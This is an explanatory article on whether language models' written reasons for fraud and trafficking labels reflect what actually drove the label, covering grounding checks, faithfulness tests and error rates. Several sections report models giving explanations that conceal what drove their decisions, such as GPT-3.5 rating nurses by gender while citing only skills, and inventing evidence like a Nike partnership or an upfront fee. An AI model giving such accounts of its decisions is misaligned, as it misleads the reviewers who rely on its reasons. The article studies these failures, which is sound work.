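# Faithfulness of the written reasons that language models give for fraud and trafficking labels

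## Labels, written reasons and what faithfulness means

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies and researchers use such models to sort messages, advertisements and reviews into categories such as fraud and not fraud. The category a model assigns to a text is the label. Users often ask the model to justify the label in a sentence or two. This justification is the written reason, which papers also call a rationale, a self-explanation or a free-text explanation. A bank clerk deciding whether to hold a payment learns more from "the sender asks for gift cards" than from the label SCAM alone, provided that the message does ask for gift cards and that this is why the model chose the label. A reason can easily meet only one of these conditions.

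### How a prompt becomes a label and a reason

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, show how this turns into classification. To find out whether a sentence is positive or negative, one gives the model the sentence followed by the words "The sentiment of the sentence is:" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. For fraud the comparison would be between

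P("SCAM" | instructions, message, "The label is:")

P("SAFE" | instructions, message, "The label is:")

If a model gives the token SCAM a probability of 0.83 and the token for the other label 0.11, the label is SCAM. The remaining 0.06 is spread over other tokens. This calculation doesn't produce a reason for the label.

The program writes by picking one token, adding it to the end of the text and computing new probabilities from the longer text. It produces the written reason in the same way, so each token of the reason depends on everything before it, including the label if the label comes first. No separate component examines how the label arose and reports on it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its first ground for doubting such reasons, arguing that a model has no access to the process that produced its prediction, so what it writes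 is unlikely to be real introspection.

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *The Trafficker's Pitch*, wrote two prompts to screen job advertisements for signs of trafficking. The shorter one contains a posting and asks for an answer in JSON, a format made of named fields. The first field, "label", takes SAFE or RISKY, and the second, "reason", takes a short, clear reason. This prompt is "zero-shot" because it contains no worked examples. The longer, "few-shot" prompt adds an example of each label and a rule to mark a posting RISKY when at least two of four warning signs are present, including vague duties and unclear pay. Such a list also gives the model wording for its reasons, whether or not the listed signs affected the label.

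### Label first or reason first

The order of the two fields matters more than it may seem. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as formulas. With x for the input text, y for the label, z for the reason and ~ for "drawn from", they are:

Label-first: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

Reason-first: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

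In label-first output, the formula for the label y does not include the reason z. The reason cannot have caused the label, because it had not been written yet, but it may still describe the cause correctly. In reason-first output, the label depends partly on the reason, so the reason can influence the label, though the formula does not guarantee a large influence.

The order of fields in the output does not always show whether the label or the reasoning came first. Many current models write hidden working before any visible output, including five of the twelve tested in *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026). Such a model can put the "label" field first in the JSON and still have written a long stretch of text before it. A template can also put the reason before the label when part of the decision has already been made. *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (Google, 2025) announced that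 output now follows the order of fields in the developer's template, and illustrated this with a spam filter in which "reason" precedes "spam_type". The template for spam opens with "reason", while the template for everything else opens with "summary", so once the model has written the word "reason", it has already classified the message as spam. The sentence that follows can only affect the choice between phishing, scam, unsolicited promotion and other.

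Mahmud measured how the order of verdict and reason affects accuracy. The task was to judge whether a piece of hardware-design code meets its specification. This is very different from labelling fraud, but the model also gives a verdict and a reason, and simulation can check the verdict. In three models, putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling those models to trace the logic step by step, with the verdict still first, tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by a point. In 15 verdict-first answers across the models, the explanation ended up contradicting the verdict. Gemma 4, for example, passed a circuit as correct and then worked out that it computed the wrong function. With the reason first, all 15 verdicts were correct. Mahmud chose the three models because they had already gained from a prompt that combined both changes, and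 accuracy hardly changed in models that reason at length anyway, so the 8-point gain applies only to models that benefit from the change. The effect can be small elsewhere. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes rerunning a judge model with the evidence and rationale before the verdict, which left 275 of 299 verdicts the same.

A reason written before the label sometimes changes it, but it is much harder to tell whether it did so in a given case. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small open models answering two-way questions. They trained a simple classifier to predict each model's final answer from its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text, taken at the last token before any reasoning. They scored the classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random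 "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.988 or higher in every model for spotting anachronisms, but between 0.69 and 0.88 for logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped accuracy most. When the researchers shifted the activations towards the opposite answer, the models often switched answers and sometimes made up premises to fit, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

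In the same experiments, however, the written reasoning could still change an answer that did not need it. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a faulty version, more than half of the anachronism answers flipped in every model.

Other work is similarly mixed. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped the model Qwen3-4B after each sentence of reasoning and forced an answer. The answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could tell, before the reasoning began, whether a model would choose to call an external tool. By contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that on its problems the answer was rarely available early and built up step by step. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. When a model can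 reach the answer without written steps, the reasons it writes before the answer may still justify a choice it had already made. Models can probably label many scam messages without written steps, though none of these experiments used fraud labels.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, a distinction that later work on explanations often returns to. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because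 it gives the judge no reason to be suspicious.

MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they’re lying?* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 rated female nursing candidates higher than male ones, even after the researchers swapped the genders. Its explanations mentioned only age, skills and traits, and a recruiter would expect to read about the last two.

Readers confuse plausibility with faithfulness mostly because plausibility is all they can see. They can read the message and the reason, and find that the reason is roughly what they would have written themselves, but they can't see the model's computation. Training makes the confusion worse. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that developers optimise models for coherent, helpful answers, and that models tend to agree with their users, so explanations lean towards what readers already believe. Researchers have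 added to the confusion by scoring explanations on human ratings or on similarity to explanations that people wrote, both of which measure plausibility.

Even usefulness is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, but the highlights would misrepresent what the model had used.

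### Four questions about one output

A further property needs a name. A reason is grounded if the input supports every factual statement that the reason makes about it. Grounding is the easiest property to check, since the text and the reason are all that a checker needs. Consider an invented text message:

> Northgate Bank: new login on your account. Confirm your details at northgate-help.example within 24 hours or we will pause your card.

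Suppose a fraudster sent the message and a model labels it SCAM. Suppose also that the model follows a crude rule, labeling any message with a web address SCAM and any other message SAFE. Here are four reasons the model might write.

| Written reason | Is the label correct? | Is the reason grounded? | Is the evidence as strong as claimed? | Did it drive the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The message is full of spelling mistakes, a common sign of fraud." | Yes | No | No, the mistakes do not exist | No |
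| "The 24-hour deadline proves that this is a scam." | Yes | Yes | No, real companies set deadlines too | No |
| "The short deadline and the threat to pause the card are pressure tactics common in scams." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The message contains a web address, and only scams do." | Yes | Yes | No, ordinary notices contain them | Yes |

The reason about pressure tactics doesn't explain the model's label, even though a fraud analyst might have written it and nothing in the message contradicts it. The model still returns SCAM if the deadline and the threat are deleted, but returns SAFE if the address is deleted. A reviewer who believed the reason would expect the model to catch a scam that sets a deadline and gives only a phone number, but the model would miss it.

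A model that flags every message containing a web address would also flag a genuine parcel notice with a tracking link. If it gave the reason "the message contains a web address", the label would be wrong but the reason would be faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that an incorrect prediction can come with an accurate account of what led to it.

Real outputs also include correct labels with wrong reasons. Of the 1,309 correct detections of faulty code that Mahmud audited, 94% named the real defect. Some of the others cited a defect that did not exist; GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each had eight or nine of these. Both models also rejected more than half of the correct code they saw, and a model that rejects nearly all code will catch most faults, sometimes for the wrong reason. A well-written reason also does not show that its label is correct. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*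 (2026) tested whether the explanations and other fields that models returned with sentiment labels helped to verify those labels, and found no reliable gain.

Whether correctness and faithfulness are linked depends on the model. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) covers the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. With ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1, explanations were about equally faithful for right and wrong answers. With Claude-4.6, they were much more faithful when the answer was right, scoring about 0.47 higher on faithfulness. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced that gap to 0.09.

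### Why no test sees the cause directly

Three of the four questions have answers outside the model. An investigation can establish who sent the message, anyone can check it for spelling mistakes, and data on ordinary bank notes would show how strong a deadline is as evidence. The fourth question, what drove the label, is about the model's computation. The Northgate example gave us the rule, but nobody has the rule for a real language model. Zhao and Daumé note in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* that one could always write out the entire computation, but no person could make sense of it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Knowing the correct label does not show whether the reason is faithful either, because a wrong label can have a faithful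 reason.

Tests therefore work indirectly, by checking something that should be true if the reason is faithful. Failing the check is evidence against faithfulness, but passing does not establish it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that existing tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model could produce matching labels and reasons through separate internal pathways.

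A failed check can also be misleading. Suppose a different model returns SCAM if a message contains a web address or a deadline. If we delete the deadline from the Northgate message, the label stays because the address is still there. A reason that cited the deadline would therefore fail the check, even though the deadline alone was enough to produce the label. The check goes wrong because it assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this as one of three assumptions behind the tests of their day. The other two are that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.

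Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three break down for language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, removing a comma can change a label, and models still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed. They conclude that existing methods do not suit self-explanations at all, which seems too strong. A tester can use repeated runs and harmless edits of the same size to measure how often the label changes anyway, then compare the edit of interest with that background rate.

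Some researchers have tried to establish a model's true reasons so that its stated reasons can be checked against them. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used extra training to give models particular preferences, so that the weight of each attribute in a decision was known in advance. The models could report those weights accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate. This is evidence against the claim that models can never describe what drives their decisions, but the method depends on experimenters setting the preferences themselves. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a less demanding approach, using a numerical method to estimate which word mattered most and treating that word as the true reason. Any error in the estimate therefore carries over to the judgement of faithfulness.

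Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model's computation leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would prefer to know how faithful the explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. It could help a fraud team to know, for example, that a model's reasons were largely faithful for phishing emails but often unfaithful for job advertisements.

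The tests in use fall into four families:

- Support tests check whether a reason favours its label over the opposite label, which it does not if, as in an example from Zhao and Daumé, the same reason serves to call a hotel review both truthful and deceptive.
- Changed-input tests, such as the one that Matton and colleagues (2025) present in *Walk the Talk?*, alter one thing in the text and compare what moved the label with what the reasons mention.
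- Attribution tests, such as Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP, estimate how much each input token contributed to the label and to the reason, and measure how closely the two sets of numbers agree.
- Simulatability tests, the kind in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), measure whether an observer predicts a model's other labels better after seeing its reasons.

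## Reasons that cite details missing from the input

In an appendix to *The Trafficker's Pitch*, Zhou and colleagues print two job advertisements with the model's reasons, so readers can check each reason against the text of the advertisement.

### A trafficking label and its reason

The zero-shot prompt gives the model no guidance on what counts as a sign of trafficking. The few-shot prompt lists four warning signs, any two of which make a posting RISKY:

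- no identifiable employer, and contact only by phone or messaging
- unclear or missing pay
- vague or unusual duties
- problematic screening or unrealistic claims

Ordinary details such as a pay range, specific duties or a company email address count towards SAFE. In doubtful cases, the model should decide by how clear the job details are.

Zhou and colleagues tried the prompts on four models and counted how often each model's label agreed with their own. They labeled an advertisement as risky if its phone number also appeared on escort websites.

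| Model | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The researchers write that the few-shot prompt consistently improved accuracy, but the figures show this only for the two Qwen models. The scores also depend heavily on the mix of advertisements. If four in five were safe, a program that always answered SAFE would score 0.80. When most advertisements are safe, a model that marks nearly everything RISKY can score as low as 0.12. The classifiers they trained on labelled advertisements scored between 0.80 and 0.92, but those classifiers produce no written reasons.

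The RISKY example is an advertisement for an online scheme called the Freedom Machines Program. Despite the request for a short reason, the model wrote well over 150 words containing about ten separate claims about the advertisement.

| Claim in the reason | What the printed advertisement contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings of $500 to $900 a day | "Earn 500–900 Daily" | Supported |
| Two hours of work a day | Nothing about hours | Not found |
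| No technical knowledge needed | Nothing about skills | Not found |
| Emphasis on financial freedom | "Discover Financial Freedom" | Supported |
| "small investment in yourself" | Nothing about paying or investing | Not found |
| Language of urgency and exclusivity | "CLICK HERE NOW", "Exclusive" | Supported |
| "only accepting 120 passionate people" | Nothing about a limit on places | Not found |
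| "time to act is now" | No such words | Not found |
| No résumé or work experience required | No mention of either | Consistent |
| No details of the work, type of employment or location | "Online Business Marketing" and little else | Mostly consistent |

The model makes eight claims that something is in the advertisement, and the printed text supports three of them. The model may have invented the other five, or Zhou and colleagues may have shortened the advertisement for the appendix. The printed text isn't enough to tell which. The missing details are oddly specific, and three of them are in quotation marks, which suggests shortening. So does the lack of a phone number in the printed text, since the researchers' labels depend on phone numbers and the SAFE example still has one. But a model trained on thousands of similar sales pitches could easily produce such phrases without seeing them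 in the advertisement. The complete posting would show whether the details were there, and it may be in the public repository that Zhou and colleagues name for their data.

The label does not depend on the missing details, because unrealistic earnings and vague duties are two warning signs, which is enough for RISKY under the few-shot rules.

The reason for the SAFE label matches its posting more closely. The posting is for a sales job at a cosmetics shop, and it contains the phone number, legal work status requirement, medical insurance and raise after two weeks that the model cites. The reason also lists the absence of fees, withheld personal documents and "any other indicators" of trafficking. The posting mentions neither fees nor withheld documents, but it asks for a "good image" and prefers "full-time fairies", probably a literal translation of Chinese slang for young women. Some screeners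 would count that preference as a warning sign.

Zhou and colleagues score only the labels, not the reasons, and report no measurement to support their remark that few-shot prompting gave more stable reasoning. The review *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) finds the same gap in EXPLICATE, a phishing-detection system in which the language model mainly writes explanations. Label accuracy does not measure whether those explanations direct reviewers to the right evidence.

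*Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) gives a clearer example of an invented detail. It describes a browser tool that judges whether web pages are malicious. In one explanation, the model wrote that a phishing page was asking for credit card details when it was not. Experts who read a sample of the tool's explanations rated 90% as correct and sufficient, 8% as partly correct or vague, and about 2% as wrong or invented.

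### Checking a reason claim by claim

A systematic check starts by splitting the reason into claims that can be true or false separately. The RISKY reason opens with a single sentence about pay, hours and skills. A checker that doesn't split this sentence may find the pay in the advertisement and accept the whole sentence, even if the hours and skills are missing. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this type of error in its own system, which tended to accept an unsplit claim when the evidence supported only part of it.

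Splitting also gives a simple score:

grounded share = supported claims ÷ all claims that something is in the input

For the RISKY reason and the printed advertisement, this share is 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375. If the full advertisement contained all five missing details, the share would be 1. So the score means little unless the checker has exactly the text that the model had, in the same language. Zhou and colleagues collected postings from Chinese and Russian job boards, and an English quotation will not match a Chinese original.

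The easiest claims to check are quotations, since a program can search the input for the quoted words. The search should not be too literal, though. *GRACE* (2026) describes a set of questions and answers about Canadian law in which a model had to quote the statutes. The model often joined the opening of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and skipped the text in between, which is normal legal practice but which a plain search would flag as fabrication. The researchers therefore sorted quotations into tiers:

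- exact: the quotation matches character for character
- normalised: it matches once the program ignores spacing and text formatting
- cleaned: it matches once the program also ignores quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation
- assembled: it consists of separate pieces that each appear word for word
- partial: the program finds at least half of the pieces
- unsupported: it fits none of these

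In the Freedom Machines advertisement, "Discover Financial Freedom" would be an exact quotation, "Guaranteed … Process That Works" would be assembled, and "time to act is now" would be unsupported. The researchers discarded any question with a partial or unsupported quotation. Assembled quotations from fraud messages also need care, because they can reverse the meaning. For example, if a bank's notice contains "we will never ask for your PIN", both "we will" and "ask for your PIN" appear word for word, but joining them leaves out "never".

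Quotations can also fail to match their source for trivial reasons. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), a model took 5.4 million quotations from descriptions of plants and animals, and a plain search found 90.12% of them in the source. Some of the misses were genuine quotations containing quotation marks, which the database stored with an extra character. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), all 21 sampled quotations that a model took from interviews appeared word for word in the data. In other cases the model had shortened a quotation with an ellipsis, as human authors do. Earlier work had implied that all of a model's interview quotations were fabricated, so the rate of fabrication in one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.

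A quotation may match the source word for word and still not support the claim beside it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked models to back every claim in a clinical answer with a word-for-word quotation. Claude-opus-5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. This standard is strict, because a quotation fails if it leaves any detail of the claim uncovered. Even so, the gap is large enough that a system that requires quotations also needs to check whether they support the claims.

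A string search can't match paraphrases, so the checker has to judge meaning. One common tool is a natural language inference model, which takes a text and a claim and returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the text implies the claim (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). An invented detail will usually be neutral. For example, the printed advertisement doesn't mention hours, so it neither implies nor contradicts "two hours a day".

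A checker that ignores the neutral probability will therefore miss many inventions. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) shows how badly this can go. The researchers checked scientific claims, and their rule for combining scores compared only entailment with contradiction:

score = P(entailment) ÷ (P(entailment) + P(contradiction))

For one clinical claim, the neutral share was 96% and the score was 0.517. The remaining 4% must have split into about 2.07% for entailment and 1.93% for contradiction, and the verdict depended on that difference. The evidence was insufficient for 1,025 claims, but the system recognised this for only 5% of them. It labelled 447 of the others supported and 531 contradicted. The sensible rule for a fraud team is to count a claim as supported only when entailment is clearly the largest of the three shares.

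Claims of absence need a separate check because a true claim such as "There is no mention of fees" has no passage to match. Language models are also weak at detecting what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text removed from a document. They did poorly, though marking each gap with a placeholder helped a lot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that review AI-written medical notes. A panel checked the problems that a model had flagged and confirmed 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions.

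The remedy in that work was to list what would disprove a claim of absence. To check "no mention of fees", a checker would search the posting for a fee, a deposit, a purchase, a training charge or an "investment", and reject the claim if any of them appeared. A longer list makes the check stronger, but "no other indicators of trafficking" can't be checked until someone writes down the indicators. Shortening the input can also make a true claim about a detail look invented, or a false claim of absence look correct.

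### Claims that interpret the text

Some claims in a reason interpret the input instead of restating it. Checking whether a posting contains a phone number is simple, but deciding whether "the language creates a sense of urgency" takes judgement. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied interpretive claims about customer service conversations, such as "the customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". They created synthetic conversations that resemble their company's private ones and asked people whether each claim was factual, meaning supported by the conversation.

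Without instructions, two annotators agreed poorly. Shin and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators started with a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then wrote a guideline for splitting each claim into its smallest parts and checking different parts in different ways. For the claim "the customer was annoyed about slow delivery", the annotator looks for an explicit mention of a delivery, then for evidence that it was slow, then for signs of annoyance, and finally for evidence that the slowness caused the annoyance. If any part fails, the whole claim is non-factual. With this guideline, kappa rose to 0.58.

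It reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed the claims on which careful readers could reasonably differ, including 31 about feelings and 53 about how two things were related. One such claim was that a customer who wrote "I'm concerned because I haven't received" an insurance card felt frustrated, and annotators disagreed on whether the concern implied frustration. Reasons for fraud labels are full of such claims. For example, "This is a tactic to attract desperate people" is about the advertiser's intention, and two analysts might never agree on it even after reading the whole advertisement. A checker should be able to return "open to interpretation" for these claims instead of having to choose yes or no.

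The finished benchmark has 410 claims, of which 345 are factual and 65 are not. Shin and colleagues ran 17 models as judges, ten times with each prompt, and scored how well they found the 65. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that are really non-factual) and recall (the share of non-factual claims that the judge flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

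OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 0.86. If its precision and recall were equal, it would find about 56 of the 65 non-factual claims, miss 9, and wrongly flag 9 factual ones. A judge that flagged every claim would score 0.27.

The step-by-step guideline did not help every judge. GPT-4o rose from 0.76 with a basic prompt to 0.84 with the full guideline and room to write out its working. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.83 to 0.76, and the small model GPT-4.1-nano fell from 0.42 to 0.31, hardly better than flagging everything. Shin and colleagues had adjusted the prompt only for o1, which probably explains part of the difference. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the scores will have dated more than the pattern of disagreement among people.

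The guideline is also lenient. Under the prompt, judges can accept "minimal implicit evidence" for an emotion, and are to conclude that a customer who asks about filing a complaint after discussing a slow delivery must have been annoyed. This standard may be fine for summarising calls, but a fraud team that applied it would accept "the sender is trying to frighten the reader" based on one stern sentence. The team would need a stricter rule for claims about a sender's intent.

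### How often models invent details

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) studied how models spot Instagram posts in which an influencer advertises a product without declaring it, a task close to fraud detection. Their 1,143 posts were 592 disclosed advertisements, 127 undisclosed ones and 424 ordinary posts. They removed tags such as "#ad" from the disclosed advertisements before giving those posts to the models.

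The prompt asked for a step-by-step justification under Dutch advertising rules before the label. One version gave only the names of the two advertising codes, another gave their full text, and a third added the official explanatory notes. The best F1 for the labels was 0.93.

Two research assistants with legal training then read the explanations that gpt-5-nano and gemini-2.5-flash-lite gave for 60 posts and marked seven types of error, several of which could appear in one explanation. They made 420 assessments, counting a post twice if both assistants read it.

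| Error | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| No legal citation | 28.57% |
| Unclear citation | 20.71% |
| Wrong interpretation of a cited rule | 8.57% |
| Cue of advertising misread or overlooked | 7.38% |
| Invented legal rule | 2.62% |
| Invented detail about the post | 2.38% |
| Reasoning contradicts the label | 0.24% |

Gui and colleagues give an example of an invented detail, an explanation in which the influencer is working with @Nike, though the post does not mention Nike. The 2.38% rate amounts to 10 of 420 assessments. It is close to the 2% rate of wrong or invented explanations in the phishing study, though the two studies defined errors differently.

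Six of the ten cases concern hidden advertisements (out of 126 assessments), four concern ordinary posts (out of 156), and none concern disclosed advertisements (out of 138). These counts are calculated from the percentages. This is too few cases for firm conclusions, but they would be consistent with a model that invents evidence mainly when the real evidence is thin, which is also when a reviewer most needs the reason to be right.

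Across all six combinations of model and prompt in the study by Gui and colleagues, mistaken cues appear in about 10% of explanations for hidden advertisements and 12% of those for ordinary posts, so hidden advertisements were not especially prone to them. Gui and colleagues highlight that hidden advertisements had the highest rate, at 28.57%, but that figure comes from six of 21 cases in a single combination.

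Supplying the legal text almost eliminated invented rules, most of which came from prompts that gave only the names of the codes. It had no such clear effect on invented details about the post, presumably because every version of the prompt included the post. Gemini invented details in 5 of 70 assessments when it had the text of the codes, and in 1 of 70 when it also had the explanatory notes. The assistants rated its explanations as equally helpful in both conditions, at 4.37 out of 5. A senior legal scholar who examined four explanations closely was less impressed, and compared the output to the work of a rather weak first-year law student. The scholar found that the explanations could seem relevant and accurate at first, but turned out to be chaotic, incomplete or wrong.

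There is reason to doubt the exact rates. On the ten posts that both assistants annotated, they agreed 89.29% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.37. Alpha is another measure of agreement corrected for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

With an observed disagreement of 10.71%, an alpha of 0.37 implies an expected disagreement of about 17%. Most explanations lack most of the errors, so two people placing their marks at random would agree about 83% of the time. The assistants agreed only slightly more, about 89% of the time. Deciding whether @Nike appears in a post should be easier than deciding whether a citation is clear, so the rates for invented details may be more reliable than the overall alpha suggests.

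### Where automatic checkers fail

Many of the errors that automatic checkers make are false alarms. *Peerify* (2026) tested how well models verify the claims that peer reviewers make about scientific papers. The researchers examined 150 errors on claims that came from the papers themselves. In 83 of them, the checker had found the right passage but did not accept the claim because one small detail, such as an exact count, did not appear there word for word. In another 54, the search step had not retrieved the relevant passage. The remaining 13 had other causes.

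Fraud messages are mostly short enough to give to the checker whole, so it does not have to search for the relevant passage. It can still be too strict, however, and might reject "$500 to $900 a day" because the advertisement has no dollar sign. In *Peerify*, giving the checkers the entire paper also did not raise their accuracy on the harder claims, which mix observation with interpretation or draw on scattered evidence.

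Small checkers can also accept claims that the document does not support. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) sorted the errors of a model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The model accepted claims because they shared words with the document, confused negations and times, and failed to combine evidence from several sentences. Sometimes it wrote a confident justification that the document did not support, which is the fault a grounding check is meant to catch. Confusing negations is a particular risk in fraud work because genuine bank messages often include a warning like "we never ask for your password". A checker that relies on shared words could accept the claim that such a message asks for a password.

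Checkers also tend to treat what someone asserts as fact. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) gives the example of a sales associate who accused a girl of stealing. Both a language model and an inference model accepted that "girl steals" follows from this, but human readers did not. Advertisements consist largely of the advertiser's assertions. The Freedom Machines advertisement supports the statement "the posting promises $500 a day" but not "the job pays $500 a day", and a checker with this weakness would pass both.

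A reason can also pass every check and still mislead. *Grounded but Misleading* (2026) points out that, for scam warnings, the same real cue can support either a warning or a harmless reading, and a reviewer cannot tell from grounding alone which is right.

### When an invented detail moves the label

An invented detail proves that a reason is ungrounded. It does not prove that the reason is unfaithful.

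The prompt in the Nike example was reason-first, so the model had already written about the made-up partnership with Nike when it chose the label. It may have labelled the post an advertisement because of that invented detail. If so, the explanation correctly identifies what influenced the label even though it misdescribes the post.

A tester with access to the model's probabilities can look into this by deleting the invented claim d from the reason z and letting the model label the post x again:

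effect of d = P(ADVERTISEMENT | x, z) − P(ADVERTISEMENT | x, z without d)

Suppose the model gives the label a probability of 0.92 when its reason includes the invented Nike claim. If the probability drops to 0.40 without the claim, the label depended heavily on it, but if it only drops to 0.90, the model would have chosen the label anyway. The tester also has to remove every later sentence that relies on the claim, or the claim will still affect the probability.

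It is unclear how often invented details change labels, and no fraud study here has measured it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that on one set of factual questions, models answered correctly 71.1% of the time when their reasoning contained no false facts and 32.2% of the time when it contained any. Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question and concluded that false facts in the reasoning encourage wrong answers. The evidence is still correlational, because nobody inserted or removed the false facts.

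*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) did intervene, and found a much weaker influence. The models reasoned about molecules and often made false claims about which groups of atoms a molecule contained. Corrupting such claims in the reasoning changed between 1% and 11% of answers, while corrupting the same information in the input changed between 16% and 78%. The invented claims mostly did not affect the answer. However, swapping the whole reasoning text changed about 30% of answers that had been correct, and Cox and colleagues changed even more answers with faulty reasoning about anachronisms.

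The chemistry models could read the true information straight from the input, which may be why a false copy in the reasoning had so little effect. An ambiguous advertisement doesn't settle which label is right, so a made-up upfront fee in the model's reasoning might well change the label it gives. This is a guess, but the deletion test could check it with little effort.

When a model writes its label first, the label can shape the reasons that follow. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that when a model had to justify a wrong label, its reasons became redundant and chaotic, and misread the text to fit the label. A detail invented this way can't have caused the label unless it was already present in the model's internal processing.

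Training on labels alone may even make inventions more common. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model produce many attempts and strengthen whatever led to the rewarded ones. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it also strengthens any false statement that happened to precede a correct answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked this in six open models. They turned each false statement h into a multiple-choice question and computed:

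memorization of h = average recall of h after the training step − recall of h just before it

The models' recall of false statements rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points when training had rewarded those statements, against 0.17 for comparable statements it had not rewarded. The models remembered statements they had taken back a moment later just as well as the others. Between about 25% and 55% of the sentences in their reasoning contained a false fact, depending on the model and the dataset. These were facts about the world or about stories the models had studied earlier, not about a message in front of them, so the figures do not apply directly to fraud labels. But a developer who rewarded attempts only for a correct SCAM label would reward one that invented a spelling mistake as much as one that found a real mistake.

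How a reviewer should treat the label depends on whether the "small investment" influenced it. If the model chose RISKY first and added the investment afterwards, the reviewer can disregard that detail without weakening the grounds for the label. If the model wrote about the investment first and chose RISKY because of it, the label rests on something that may not exist, and the reviewer should judge the advertisement again from the start.

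## Reasons that treat weak cues as strong evidence

A reason can cite a detail that is in the text but overstate its strength as evidence. The Freedom Machines advertisement promises financial freedom, and the model's reason linked this appeal to "a common strategy in human trafficking and forced labor recruitment". Sellers of courses, franchises and commission-only jobs make the same promise. Checking the reason against the advertisement won't catch this error, because the promise is there. The promise's value as evidence of trafficking depends on how often other advertisements make it.

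### Likelihood ratios and base rates

Suppose that traffickers do commonly promise financial freedom. If everyone else promises it just as often, the promise is worthless as evidence. The likelihood ratio compares the two groups:

likelihood ratio = P(cue | risky) ÷ P(cue | safe)

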